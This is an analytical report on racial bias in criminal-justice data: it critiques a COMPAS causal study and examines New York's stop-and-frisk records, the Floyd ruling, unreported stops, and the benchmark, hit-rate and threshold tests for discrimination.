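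Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first estimate the effect of race on COMPAS scores with three causal methods. The first weights defendants so that Black defendants and everyone else have similar characteristics overall. If Black defendants are younger on average, for example, young Black defendants count for less. The second matches defendants who are similar in respects other than race and discards the rest. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to group similar defendants and compares scores within each group. They report that being Black raised the score by 12% to 19%, depending on the method.

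This result can be read as causal only if the methods account for every other difference between the groups that affects the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables doesn't include it. The list does include the recommended level of supervision, which presumably depends on the score. The estimate may therefore partly reflect differences in prior offences, a problem that also affects other attempts to isolate the role of race in COMPAS.

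Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also find that models amplify the bias in the data. In the original records, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. After they trained a logistic regression on those records, the ratio in its predictions was 2.66. They attribute this to biased arrest data, but the model was trained to predict COMPAS's high and low ratings, without data on who was rearrested.

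A simpler explanation is that turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers exaggerates differences between groups. If COMPAS rated 60% of younger defendants and 30% of older ones as high risk, a model trained to predict those ratings from age alone would rate all the younger defendants as high risk and none of the older ones. This amplification matters to anyone who trains a model on past decisions, but it is not evidence that COMPAS itself amplified a bias in arrests.

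Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then applied fairness constraints to models of this kind and compared the predictions with actual rearrests, using the corrected two-year file. Adding up their counts for 1,244 people gives:

| | No constraint | Statistical parity | No constraint (second test) | Error-rate balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged as high risk | 24% | 2% | 35% | 18% |
| Missed, of 441 with a new arrest | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
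| Wrongly flagged, of 803 without one | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

The model with statistical parity achieves equality by flagging almost nobody. Error-rate balance barely changes the total number of errors, because the model misses 110 more people who had a new arrest but wrongly flags 102 fewer who did not. A court could make a similar exchange by raising the threshold for everyone. The test therefore mixes the effect of the fairness constraint with the effect of flagging fewer people, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues had separated by holding the detention rate at 30%. The constraint also equalised errors in predicting COMPAS's rating, so the errors in predicting rearrest remain unequal. The constrained model missed 51% of Black defendants with a new arrest and 72% of other defendants with one.

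Cofone and Khern-am-nuai grant that constraints can reduce accuracy in predicting rearrest, but they argue that courts want to predict offending, especially violent offending, and that a constraint may correct for the bias in arrests. If the correction is no larger than the bias, they argue, it does not reduce public safety. They also cite work on model multiplicity, the finding that several models can be equally accurate overall while differing in how they treat each group. This finding is compatible with the single-threshold theorem, which assumes that the court knows everyone's true risk. Real models only approximate that risk, so a court may be able to find one that is fairer and no less accurate.

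The two studies disagree more about what counts as accuracy than about the data. Both find that fairness constraints can worsen predictions of recorded rearrest, and both accept that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Comparing their results can't settle the dispute because the studies used different labels and only one kept the number of people flagged constant.

They do disagree about one fact, which is how far arrest records misstate offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that their estimate of 12% to 19% is similar to an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention found elsewhere, and call this a strong indication that biased arrests are the cause. But the two figures measure different things, and neither compares arrests with offences.

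Corbett-Davies and Goel's example uses thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. These would not reduce public safety if defendants at the two thresholds were equally likely to commit a violent crime. For that to be true, arrest records would have to overstate Black defendants' risk, relative to white defendants', by a factor of about 1.8, which is roughly the whole recorded difference in violent rearrest between the groups (21% against 12%). Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is in line with victims' reports, which makes a distortion that large seem unlikely for violent crime. A smaller distortion would still justify some adjustment, and the case for adjustment is stronger for minor offences.

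## What do the stop-and-frisk records contain?

Each row in New York's stop-and-frisk files is one officer's account of one stop. The record ends with the encounter, which usually lasted a few minutes, while the Florida file covers the two years after each defendant was scored.

### From a question to an arrest

New York's courts sort street encounters into four levels. The court-appointed monitor, Mylan Denerstein, lists the grounds each level requires in *Underreporting of Terry Stops by the NYPD* (2024). Judge Shira Scheindlin's ruling in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) sets out the federal rules for the frisks and searches that can follow a stop.

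| Step | What the officer does | Grounds the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, request for information | Approaches and asks questions | An objective, credible reason |
| Level 2, common-law inquiry | Asks more pointed questions | A founded suspicion that crime might be present |
| Level 3, stop | Detains the person | Reasonable suspicion of a crime |
| Frisk | Pats down the outer clothing | Reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous |
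| Search | Reaches into the clothing | Reasonable suspicion that an object felt in the frisk is a weapon |
| Level 4, arrest or summons | Takes the person into custody or issues a ticket | Probable cause |

A stop, a frisk and a search each need their own legal grounds, and officers often have grounds for the stop but not for the frisk or search that follows. In *Thirty-Second Report*, Denerstein (2026) judged 91% of reported stops from the last quarter of 2025 lawful, but only 76% of frisks and 75% of searches.

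Officers must file a stop report for Level 3 encounters but not for Levels 1 and 2. An encounter becomes a stop when a reasonable person would no longer feel free to end it, which can take very little force. Scheindlin cites an appeals court that found a stop where an officer twice told someone to "hold on a second" and the person obeyed. The same court found no stop where two officers in a dormitory lobby asked a man to show his hands. Officers decide whether an encounter was a stop, so the number of rows in the file depends partly on their judgement.

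### One row of the 2012 file

For most of the period that researchers study, officers recorded stops on a two-sided paper form called the UF-250. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026), a paper on police use of force, reproduces the version dated November 2002. The yearly files on the NYPD's *Stop, Question and Frisk Data* page begin with 2003. The file for 2012 has 532,911 rows and 112 columns, largely because each checkbox has its own column. An ordinary row might look like this (the details are invented):

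| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 9:40 p.m., 75th Precinct, on the street |
| Observation before the stop | 1 minute |
| Length of the stop | 5 minutes |
| Suspected crime | Criminal possession of a weapon |
| Circumstances that led to the stop | Furtive movements |
| Additional circumstances | Area has a record of this type of offence |
| Person stopped | Black man, 22, 5 feet 10 inches, 160 pounds, medium build |
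| Frisked? | Yes, because his clothing might conceal a weapon |
| Searched? | No |
| Weapon or other contraband found? | No |
| Arrest or summons? | Neither |

Each row represents one stop rather than one person. A man stopped three times in 2012 would take up three rows, and nothing would connect them, because the public files contain no names. For the same reason, nobody can match the rows to court records, as ProPublica did in Florida, to find out whether an arrest led to a conviction.

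Officers wrote in the suspected crime themselves, and many did so carelessly. According to Scheindlin, the share of forms that named no specific crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009. Some officers left the space blank, and others wrote only "felony" or "misdemeanor".

Officers record the reasons for a stop by ticking boxes on a form. From 2004 to 2009, excluding stops that began with a radio call, they ticked "Furtive Movements" on 42% of forms and the box for a high-crime area on 55%. One officer testified that a furtive movement could include "changing direction", "getting a little nervous" or looking over one's shoulder. Neither box was a good sign of crime. Stops were 18% more likely to end in an arrest when the officer had not ticked furtive movements, and 22% more likely when the high-crime box was left blank. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*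 (2018) warns that such reasons may be proxies for discrimination. If officers are quicker to treat nervousness as a sign of guilt in Black pedestrians, a model that uses the furtive-movements column takes in that bias along with what the officers observed.

Unlike the Florida file, the form has separate boxes for "Black Hispanic" and "White Hispanic", so analysts have to decide which group Black Hispanic people belong to. Scheindlin writes that the plaintiffs' expert counted them as Black.

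The result columns show whether the officer frisked the person and whether a weapon turned up, but not always which step uncovered it. The court calculated that 1.5% of frisks found a weapon, but it had to assume that every weapon came from a stop with a frisk, so the true rate may be a little lower. Officers searched inside the person's clothing in 8% of stops. They found a weapon in 9% of those searches and other contraband in 14%.

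An arrest does not show that the original suspicion was right. Officers may stop someone on suspicion of robbery and then arrest him on an old warrant or for marijuana, which accounted for 16% of arrests after stops in 2012. They can also issue a summons for an offence too minor to justify a UF-250 stop, such as drinking in public.

### The rise and fall in stops

The NYCLU lists the number of recorded stops for every year since 2002, along with how many ended without an arrest or a summons:

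| Year | Recorded stops | No arrest or summons |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 160,851 | 87% |
| 2006 | 506,491 | 90% |
| 2011 | 685,724 | 88% |
| 2012 | 532,911 | 89% |
| 2013 | 191,851 | 88% |
| 2014 | 45,787 | 82% |
| 2016 | 12,404 | 76% |
| 2021 | 8,947 | 61% |
| 2022 | 15,102 | 65% |
| 2023 | 16,971 | 68% |
| 2024 | 25,386 | 69% |

For 2025, a police spokesperson gave a figure of under 30,000, according to the Amsterdam News (2026).

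Recorded stops began to decline before the *Floyd* ruling of August 2013. They fell by 22% in 2012, 64% in 2013 and 76% in 2014, so the ruling can't be the only cause.

These yearly counts can be used to check the sample sizes in research papers. The counts for 2008 to 2012 add up to 2,941,390, the same number of records that *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* starts with. The counts for 2008 to 2013 add up to 3.13 million, but *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) reports over 4 million stops for those six years. That number is closer to the 4.4 million in *Floyd*, which covers a different period.

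### What the court found

Scheindlin heard the case without a jury over nine weeks and found the city liable. She ruled that officers had violated the Fourth Amendment by stopping and frisking people without reasonable suspicion, and that the city had violated the Fourteenth by discriminating by race.

The first finding rested largely on the UF-250 database. Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia law professor who testified for the plaintiffs, classified stops by the boxes that officers had ticked. Scheindlin concluded from his analysis that at least 200,000 of the 4.4 million stops lacked reasonable suspicion, even on the officers' own account. She thought the real number was far higher. Fagan did not class a stop as apparently unjustified if the officer had ticked both furtive movements and a high-crime area, so the invented stop above would have passed his test. An officer with good grounds could also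 have ticked too few boxes, which would make a lawful stop look unlawful, but Fagan's generous treatment of vague reasons probably affected the count more.

The court also examined 19 individual stops. It found nine of them unconstitutional, along with the frisks that followed. In another five, the stop was lawful but the frisk was not, and in the last five, the plaintiffs failed to prove their case.

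Scheindlin found that the department had an unwritten policy of stopping "the right people". In practice, this meant young Black and Hispanic men, because they appeared often in local crime complaints. She called this indirect racial profiling. She relied partly on statistical comparisons, which the city's experts disputed. She also found that senior officials had been deliberately indifferent to unconstitutional stops. They had pressed officers to make more stops, while supervisors checked how many stops each officer made but not whether the stops were lawful.

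### Changes that break the series

Scheindlin criticised the UF-250 for letting officers tick boxes without explaining their suspicion, and her order on remedies required a written explanation. Until 2017, officers filled in the forms by hand and staff typed them into a database, which could introduce copying errors. The form then became electronic, and the files from 2017 onwards have different columns. They have no separate column for furtive movements, which were once among the most common reasons for a stop. Researchers therefore can't track that reason past the change, and a model that relies on it will not run on recent data. The department publishes a separate codebook for each year, and anyone who combines years has to match the columns by hand.

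Officers ticked more reasons on the form over time, even though the form stayed the same. Between 2004 and 2009, the average rose from 1.01 to 1.47 on the front and from 1.53 to 1.93 on the back. The stops may have become better justified, but officers may also have learned to tick more boxes.

The mix of stops has also changed. Officers frisked 52% of the people they stopped between 2004 and mid-2012, and frisked or searched 77% from 2022 to 2024. A higher rate of arrests or weapons in recent files may therefore mean that officers now record fewer weak stops, rather than that they judge the same situations better.

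Before July 2024, the police had to publish data only on stops, as the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* explains. A city law called the How Many Stops Act now requires officers to report Level 1 and Level 2 encounters too, on different forms. Officers therefore have less reason to label a stop as Level 2 to avoid paperwork, so some of the increase in recorded stops may come from better reporting.

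### Stops that officers never record

The court ordered officers to report every stop, but for years nobody had a good way to check whether they did, until body-worn cameras provided one. For each quarter of 2022 and 2023, the monitor's team watched 225 videos of encounters, decided which ones were stops, and asked the department whether it had a report for each stop.

In 2023 the team identified 125 stops, and officers had reported 74 of them, or 59%. Most of the missing reports came from encounters that officers had labelled Level 2:

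| Officer's label, 2023 | Videos watched | Actual stops | Stops with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 400 | 52 | 9 |
| Level 3 | 100 | 64 | 62 |
| No label | 200 | 7 | 2 |

The monitor found that when officers called an encounter a stop, they almost always reported it. *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), from ISLG, a research institute at the City University of New York, reports a larger gap. Retired judges who reviewed footage from 2022 found that officers had filed no report for 23% of the people they stopped in encounters the officers themselves had labelled as stops. The two results may be compatible, because the monitor counted videos and the judges counted people. If an officer stops three people and reports only one, the video counts as reported even though two of the people have no report.

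The monitor's team chose many Level 2 videos, where it expected to find unreported stops, so its sample did not represent the whole city and is difficult to scale up. In 2023 officers recorded almost four million Level 1 videos. If even 1% of them showed stops, that would be about 40,000 videos. Denerstein assumed, as an example, that five officers filmed each encounter, and got about 13,000 stops hidden among the Level 1 and unlabelled videos, compared with 16,971 in the official count for that year. But the 1% comes from two videos out of 200, so the true number could be several times higher or lower.

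A newer report reweights the audit to match the citywide mix of encounters. In its summary of the corrected version, dated October 2026, the NYPD Monitor estimates that officers failed to report over 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18% of the total. The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Fails to Report Almost 10K Stops* predates the correction. The same method gives reporting rates of 60% for 2022 and 82% for 2024. Recorded stops rose by 68% between those years, from 15,102 to 25,386, but dividing each count by its reporting rate gives about 25,000 and 31,000 actual stops, a rise of about 23%.

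Some kinds of stops are also more likely to be missing than others. In the 2023 audit, officers in specialized units reported about half of their stops, while patrol officers reported about two-thirds. More than 70% of the specialized units' reported stops were self-initiated, meaning they began with something the officer saw rather than a call for help. In the last quarter of 2025, Denerstein judged 83% of self-initiated stops lawful, compared with 95% of those that began with a radio call. For frisks, the figures were 63% and 88%. The public files therefore probably make the department's stops look better founded than they are.

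Even the reweighted estimate leaves out stops that officers made with their cameras off, which the monitor cannot count. No estimate exists for the peak years, because officers did not yet wear cameras. The court noted that at least two of the 19 stops it examined had no UF-250. Peter Zimroth, the previous monitor, found substantial evidence of unreported stops from 2016 to 2019 and warned that they might undermine statistical tests for racial disparity, according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *Monitor* (2021).

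### People and outcomes missing from the files

Even if officers reported every stop, the files would leave out the people they watched but did not stop. Researchers can count the Black and white pedestrians whom officers stopped in a precinct, but not those who behaved the same way and were not stopped. Any test for bias in the decision to stop therefore needs outside information about who was on the street or who was committing crimes.

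The records also lack outcomes for many of the people who do appear in them. If the officer did not frisk or search someone, an entry of "no weapon" means only that nobody checked. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* reports that from 2008 to 2012, officers made 376,488 stops on suspicion of weapon possession, frisked or searched the person in 325,800 of them, and found a weapon 10,885 times. For the other 50,688 stops, the files do not reliably show whether the person was armed.

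## Do the stop-and-frisk records show racial bias?

Between 2008 and 2012, more than 80% of the people New York officers recorded stopping were Black or Hispanic, compared with about half of the city's residents. No study of the files disputes this, but studies disagree about whether officers stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence than white people. The files omit people whom officers did not stop, so every test has to make an assumption about them or find a way to do without them.

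### Stops compared with earlier arrests

*An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's “Stop-and-Frisk” Policy* (Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, 2007) used records of about 175,000 stops from January 1998 to March 1999. (Fagan later testified for the plaintiffs in *Floyd*.) Black people made up 51% of those stopped and 26% of residents, while Hispanic people made up 33% of those stopped and 24% of residents. Howard Safir, then the police commissioner, thought residents were the wrong comparison. He told the City Council that the racial make-up of those stopped matched that of violent crime suspects, as described by victims.

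Nobody has a count of crimes by the offender's race, so Gelman and colleagues used 1997 arrests as a substitute. For each 1997 arrest in the same group, officers made 1.24 stops of white people, 1.54 of Black people and 1.72 of Hispanic people. Relative to arrests, they stopped Black people about a quarter more often than white people, and Hispanic people about 40% more often.

Citywide ratios can mislead if officers simply make more stops in some neighbourhoods, whoever is there. To allow for this, the researchers modelled each group's stops in each of 75 precincts:

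expected stops = 15/12 × arrests in 1997 × e^(μ + α + β + ε)

The fraction adjusts for comparing fifteen months of stops with twelve months of arrests. μ is a constant, β is higher in precincts where officers stop everyone more, and ε allows for leftover variation. The term of interest is α, which differs by racial group. For violent crime it was 0.41 for Black people and −0.51 for white people. The difference is 0.92, and e^0.92 is 2.5, so officers stopped Black people 2.5 times as often as white people with the same number of earlier arrests in the same precinct. The same calculation for each type of suspected crime gives these multiples of the white rate:

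| Suspected crime | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Weapons | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Property crime | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Drugs | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The first two rows cover more than two-thirds of the stops. The estimates barely changed when the researchers grouped the precincts differently or changed how the model used arrests.

The weakness of this analysis is that it uses arrests to represent crime. If police arrested Black offenders more readily than white ones, the true disparity in stops is larger than the table shows. Gelman and colleagues also warned that their results did not necessarily mean the department had acted unfairly. The state attorney general's office read a sample of the forms and judged that 15% failed to state a reasonable suspicion, with about the same share for every racial group. That similarity might suggest equal treatment, but it shows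 only that officers justified their stops equally well on paper, since they wrote the explanations themselves.

### Why the comparison population matters so much

The number of stops of Black people is twice what would be expected when compared against residents, a quarter higher than expected against all arrests, and slightly lower than expected against property arrests in the same precinct. Residents are the right benchmark for measuring how heavily the practice falls on each group. Arrests are a better benchmark for testing bias, but the ideal one would be the people who behaved suspiciously where an officer could see them, and nobody has counted them.

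The choice of benchmark can make the measured racial disparity much smaller. In *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?*, a RAND study commissioned by the police department, Ridgeway (2008) examined half a million stops from 2006, 89% of which involved nonwhite people. He compared the stops with several outside populations and concluded that racial differences existed but were much smaller than the raw figures suggested. He also used an internal benchmark, which compares officers with their colleagues instead of with the public. Of about 3,000 officers, only 15 stopped an unusually high number of Black and Hispanic people. However, this method can't detect bias that most officers share, because it only identifies officers who differ from their colleagues.

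### What hit rates say about officers' standards

The hit-rate test needs no comparison population because it uses only the people officers stopped. The reasoning is that if officers require equally strong evidence to stop anyone, their stops should succeed, or produce a "hit", equally often in each group. A lower hit rate for Black people would suggest that officers stop them on weaker evidence. *No Runs, Few Hits, and Many Errors* applies the test to nearly five million New York stops. It also argues from incentives that an unbiased officer who wants hits would make fewer stops of whichever group produced fewer hits.

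In the 1998–99 data, 1 in 7.9 stops of white people led to an arrest, compared with 1 in 8.8 for Hispanic people and 1 in 9.5 for Black people. Gelman and colleagues treated this difference only as supporting evidence of bias, because officers also decide whom to arrest. The higher rate for white people could mean that officers arrested them too readily. The researchers didn't believe that explanation but couldn't rule it out.

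*An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program* (Coviello and Persico, 2013) repeated the test on 2.6 million stops of Black and white people from 2003 to 2011 and reached the opposite conclusion. It first found the same pattern, with about 6.1% of stops of white people ending in an arrest and a rate about a third of a percentage point lower for Black people. But precincts differ widely in how often a stop leads to an arrest, and pooling them can create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose officers in one precinct stop 900 Black and 100 white people and arrest 3% of each group, while officers in another stop 100 Black and 900 white people and arrest 6% of each. The combined arrest rate is then 3.3% for Black people and 5.7% for white people.

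After adjusting for precinct, Coviello and Persico found that stops of Black people were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to end in an arrest than stops of white people. They concluded that officers were not biased against Black people when choosing whom to stop.

Adjusting for precinct is clearly right for this question, but the conclusion is fragile. The 0.4-point difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance once the calculation allows for similarities among stops in the same precinct. The result also reverses for summonses. Within precincts, stops of Black people were 1.8 points less likely to produce one. Coviello and Persico weighed the two outcomes against each other:

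value of a stop = w × arrest + (1 − w) × summons

Stops of the groups are equally productive at w = 0.82, which makes one arrest worth about four and a half summonses. The test shows bias against Black people only if officers value arrests less than this. If an arrest and a summons counted equally, for example, stops of Black people would be less productive by 1.4 points. Coviello and Persico consider a ratio of four or more plausible, but they have no data on what officers value.

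The department required a form only after certain events, such as a frisk or an arrest, and officers filed 35% of the forms voluntarily. Among the mandatory reports alone, adjusting for precinct did not make stops of Black people look more productive. Coviello and Persico set this result aside because an officer can't know beforehand which stops will require a form. Their objection to the smaller sample is fair, but it leaves their main result dependent on the optional reports, none of which involved an arrest. If officers filed more of these for white people than for Black people, the extra reports alone lowered the white hit rate.

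Coviello and Persico also tried to check for bias in arrests by comparing arrest rates for the same type of crime, and found no significant racial difference. But the form records the crime an officer suspected before the stop, so the check doesn't show that people who had done the same thing were equally likely to be arrested. In the published version (2015), they kept their conclusion about stops but reported "suggestive evidence" of bias in the decision to frisk.

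### A predicted chance of a weapon for every stop

In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) examined only the 760,502 stops between 2008 and 2012 in which the officer suspected criminal possession of a weapon. Finding a weapon directly confirms that suspicion, and an officer has less discretion over whether a weapon turns up than over whether to make an arrest.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on 301,513 stops for suspected weapon possession from 2009 and 2010, using only what an officer could have known before the stop. The model included the person's race, sex, age and build, the time and place, the reasons ticked on the form, and the previous year's hit rate nearby. It also included every pairwise combination of these, for 7,705 variables in all, so a suspicious object could raise the predicted chance of a weapon more on the street than in a subway station.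 They then used the model to predict the chance of a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012.

The model ranked the new stops well, with an AUC of 0.83. It was also well calibrated, which matters more for comparing groups. Officers found weapons about as often as the model predicted, both for each race overall and for each race within individual precincts. The low predictions for Black people therefore reflected how rarely officers found weapons in those stops.

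| | Black people | Hispanic people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops that found a weapon | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| Stops with less than a 1% chance of finding one | 49% | 34% | 19% |

Across all groups, 43% of the stops, or about 124,000 in two years, had less than a 1% chance of finding a weapon. This suggests that Fagan's count of unjustified stops in *Floyd*, about one in twenty, was very lenient. It doesn't prove that the stops were illegal, because courts have never defined reasonable suspicion as a percentage. The model could also underestimate some chances if officers noticed things the form doesn't cover, although the law expects them to be able to state their reasons.

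Much of the racial gap in hit rates, the share of weapon stops that found a weapon, came from where the stops took place. Officers made many weapon stops on weak evidence in high-crime, mostly Black and Hispanic areas, especially in public housing. Citywide, the hit rate for white people was about 4.5 times the rate for Black people. Within the same precinct and type of location, it was about twice the rate for Black people on average.

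Goel and colleagues used the model to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in 178,742 stops of Black people if the person had been white and everything else on the form had stayed the same. The average estimate rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. Officers had apparently stopped Black people on less evidence than white people in similar circumstances, and the difference appeared in nearly every area. But 3.8% is still far below the 11% for white people overall, so differences in the circumstances of the stops account for about 85% of the original gap.

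For Black people stopped in public housing, location affected the rate of weapon finds more than race did. Officers found weapons in 1% of these stops. The model predicts 1.3% if the same people had been white, and 2% if they had been Black but stopped on the street in the same precinct.

Because the comparison still relies on average hit rates, infra-marginality could distort it. White and Black people in the same circumstances may differ in how many carry weapons very openly. The comparison also can't distinguish prejudice from honest error. An officer might knowingly apply a lower standard to Black people, or might wrongly believe that the same bulge is more likely to be a gun if the person is Black.

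### How many weapons would fewer stops have found?

Goel and colleagues also ranked the 2011–2012 stops by their predicted chance of finding a weapon. The top 6% contained half of all the weapons found, and officers found a weapon in about one in four of those stops. The top 58% contained 90% of the weapons. Black people accounted for 61% of all weapon stops, but would have accounted for 44% if police had made only the top-ranked tenth.

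An officer can't run a model with thousands of variables on a street corner, so the researchers reduced it to a score: three points for a suspicious object, one for the sights and sounds of criminal activity, and one for a suspicious bulge. Furtive movements received no points. The officer makes the stop if the total reaches a threshold set for that area. Under this rule, officers would find half of the weapons with 8% of the stops.

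Most of the weapons were knives. Guns made up 12% of the weapons found between 2008 and 2012, and 95% of weapon stops in the last two of those years had less than a 1% chance of finding a gun. The ranking works for guns too, since the top 12% of stops contain most of them.

The department made a cut of this kind, though without a model. In the last four months of 2013, officers recorded 3,985 weapon stops, down from 33,683 in the same months of 2012, and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimate that the best 3,985 stops would have had a hit rate of 17%.

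These estimates cover only stops officers had already chosen to make, so the model could help them drop weak stops but not find new people to stop. They also depend on people carrying weapons as often as before. If frequent stops deterred some people from carrying weapons, as the department's supporters believed, counting the weapons found would understate what the other 94% of stops achieved.

### The threshold test

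Because of infra-marginality, a hit rate alone can't reveal an officer's standard. In Raleigh, North Carolina, for example, Simoiu and colleagues found that hit rates suggested, probably wrongly, that police discriminated against white drivers. Their threshold test uses both search rates and hit rates. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applies this test to traffic stops across the country and describes it as a hybrid of the benchmark and hit-rate approaches.

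The test begins with a simplified account of an officer's decision. The officer looks at a person and forms an accurate estimate of the chance that they have a weapon. If the chance is above a threshold *t*, the officer frisks them, and otherwise lets them go. The threshold may differ by race and precinct. This account links two rates in the records to two things that nobody can observe, the threshold and the spread of risk:

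frisk rate = share of people whose risk is above *t*

hit rate = average risk of the people above *t*

Suppose officers stop 100 people in each of three groups:

| Group | Risk of having a weapon | Threshold | Frisked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 people at 1%, 30 at 5%, 20 at 20% | 10% | 20 | 20% |
| B | The same as group A | 3% | 50 | 11% |
| C | 50 people at 1%, 50 at 20% | 10% | 50 | 20% |

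Officers frisk half the people in both B and C, a higher rate than in A, because they apply a lower standard to B and because more people in C are high risk. Frisk rates alone would suggest that officers treat B and C alike and are harsher on both than on A, but hit rates make it possible to tell the two causes apart.

The actual calculation works backward from the rates to the thresholds and risks that best explain them. Two rates for one group in one precinct are not enough to determine both a threshold and a whole distribution of risk. The test therefore assumes that each distribution has a standard shape and combines an effect of race, which is the same in every precinct, with an effect of precinct, which is the same for every race. Three groups in 75 precincts give 450 rates, from which the model estimates 225 thresholds and about 156 other quantities.

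Emma Pierson, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel ran a threshold test on 2.7 million New York stops from 2008 to 2012 in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*. They described risk with two numbers, the share of people who have a weapon and how clearly those people stand out from the rest. This cut computing time from nearly two hours to under a minute. In their results, officers consistently frisked Black and Hispanic people at lower thresholds of risk than white people in the same precinct.

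The gap persisted when the researchers added random variation to the thresholds and when they analysed the data separately by year, time of day, age and sex. They also replaced race with the day of the week, which shouldn't matter much, and the estimated thresholds were roughly equal. The model reproduced frisk rates almost exactly, but its hit rates were typically off by 2.5 percentage points, a large error when only about 1.5% of frisks find a weapon.

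Pierson and colleagues extended the test to the decision to stop someone, using about 723,000 weapon stops. They had no record of the people officers passed by, so they assumed that officers were equally likely to encounter every resident of a precinct. If a precinct were 30% white and 70% Black, and officers stopped 1% of the white people they encountered and 3% of the Black people, white people would make up 12.5% of the stops. They fitted the model's thresholds to reproduce both the racial mix of stops and the hit rates.

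It put the threshold for white people at about 6%, for Hispanic people at about 2% and for Black people at about 1%. Census figures are a poor guide to who is on the street, particularly in business districts, so the researchers refitted the model with anywhere from half to twice the census share of white people. The thresholds moved very little:

| Group | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
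| White people | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Hispanic people | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Black people | 0.8% | 1.2% |

They were so stable partly because a different population estimate doesn't change the hit rates, which were much higher for white people.

A more serious weakness is that the test assumes one threshold for each race in each precinct. Simoiu and colleagues had warned that it could find discrimination where there was none if search policies varied within a department, for example because officers searched more readily in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Goel and colleagues found such a difference within precincts between public housing and the street. If stops of Black people were more often in public housing, the test would attribute some of the lower standard there to race. The published checks cover time, age and sex but not type of location. The gap between 6% and 1% therefore probably overstates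 racial bias, though Goel and colleagues still found a racial difference after accounting for housing.

### Daylight and darkness

*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) combines the threshold test with an idea from research on traffic stops. Officers have more trouble seeing someone's race in the dark, so if bias affects whom they stop, racial differences in stops should shrink after sunset. To avoid comparing afternoons with midnights, researchers use only clock times that are light in one part of the year and dark in another, such as 8 p.m., which is dark in February but can be light in May.

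Yuan and Ye started with the 723,553 weapon stops that Pierson and colleagues had used. They kept only stops made during those hours and removed those between sunset and dusk, which left 146,491. They first ran the ordinary threshold test separately on the daylight and darkness stops. It estimated very different spreads of risk for the same racial group before and after dark, which conflicts with the comparison's assumption that visibility changes but people's risk does not.

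Their version makes two changes. Each racial group in a precinct has a single distribution of risk, day and night, and the threshold in darkness can't be higher than the threshold in daylight:

threshold in darkness = threshold in daylight − decay, where decay ≥ 0

The overall result matched the earlier one, with lower thresholds for minority pedestrians than for white ones. Yuan and Ye also report disparities in precincts where the ordinary test had missed them. They then compared the change in the racial gap after dark with satellite measurements of artificial light. The gap fell considerably at night in some brightly lit precincts, where officers could presumably still see people well, but hardly fell in some of the darkest. They suggest that policing practices explain these patterns better than visibility does.

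The second change is hard to justify. Poor visibility should bring the thresholds for different groups closer together, which could happen if the threshold for Black people rose at night, but the model rules this out. Yuan and Ye's proof that lower thresholds at night must also be more equal is mistaken. If the thresholds fell from 6% to 5.4% for white people and from 5% to 1% for Black people, the gap would grow from 1 to 4.4 percentage points.

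Their simulation doesn't settle the matter either. The new test identified more of the truly biased precincts than the ordinary test did, but the simulated officers followed the rules that the new test assumes. Even so, it estimated their thresholds less accurately than the ordinary test. The daylight comparison is also hard to interpret in New York because, at any given hour, the dark stops come from winter and the light ones from summer, when people wear fewer clothes that could hide a weapon. The study is stronger evidence that stops in daylight and darkness differ than that race causes the difference.

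### Which assumptions divide the studies?

The findings on frisks are fairly consistent. The threshold test shows a lower standard for frisking Black and Hispanic people, and even Coviello and Persico found some evidence of bias at that step. For weapon stops, comparisons with arrests, hit rates and estimated thresholds all agree on the direction of bias. Gaebler and Goel prove that, under a common statistical assumption, at least one of the benchmark and hit-rate tests must be right, so both are right when they agree. They applied this to police searches in California, where the comparison population was known because it consisted of people officers had already stopped. For New York's stops that population is uncertain, and the benchmark and hit-rate results come from different years, so the proof supports the finding but doesn't guarantee it.

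The main disagreement is between Coviello and Persico, who found no bias in stops, and Goel and colleagues, who did. Both studies adjusted for precinct. Coviello and Persico assumed that an arrest for any offence was a fair measure of a successful stop, and that stops for all kinds of suspected crime could be analysed together. Goel and colleagues compared weapon stops only with other weapon stops, and accounted for housing, time of day and the officer's stated reasons. Goel and colleagues got similar results when they counted arrests instead of weapons, so the choice of outcome can't explain the whole difference. Their comparison is more convincing for weapon stops, but those were only about a quarter of all stops. They also found a similar racial difference in drug stops, which made up another tenth of the total.

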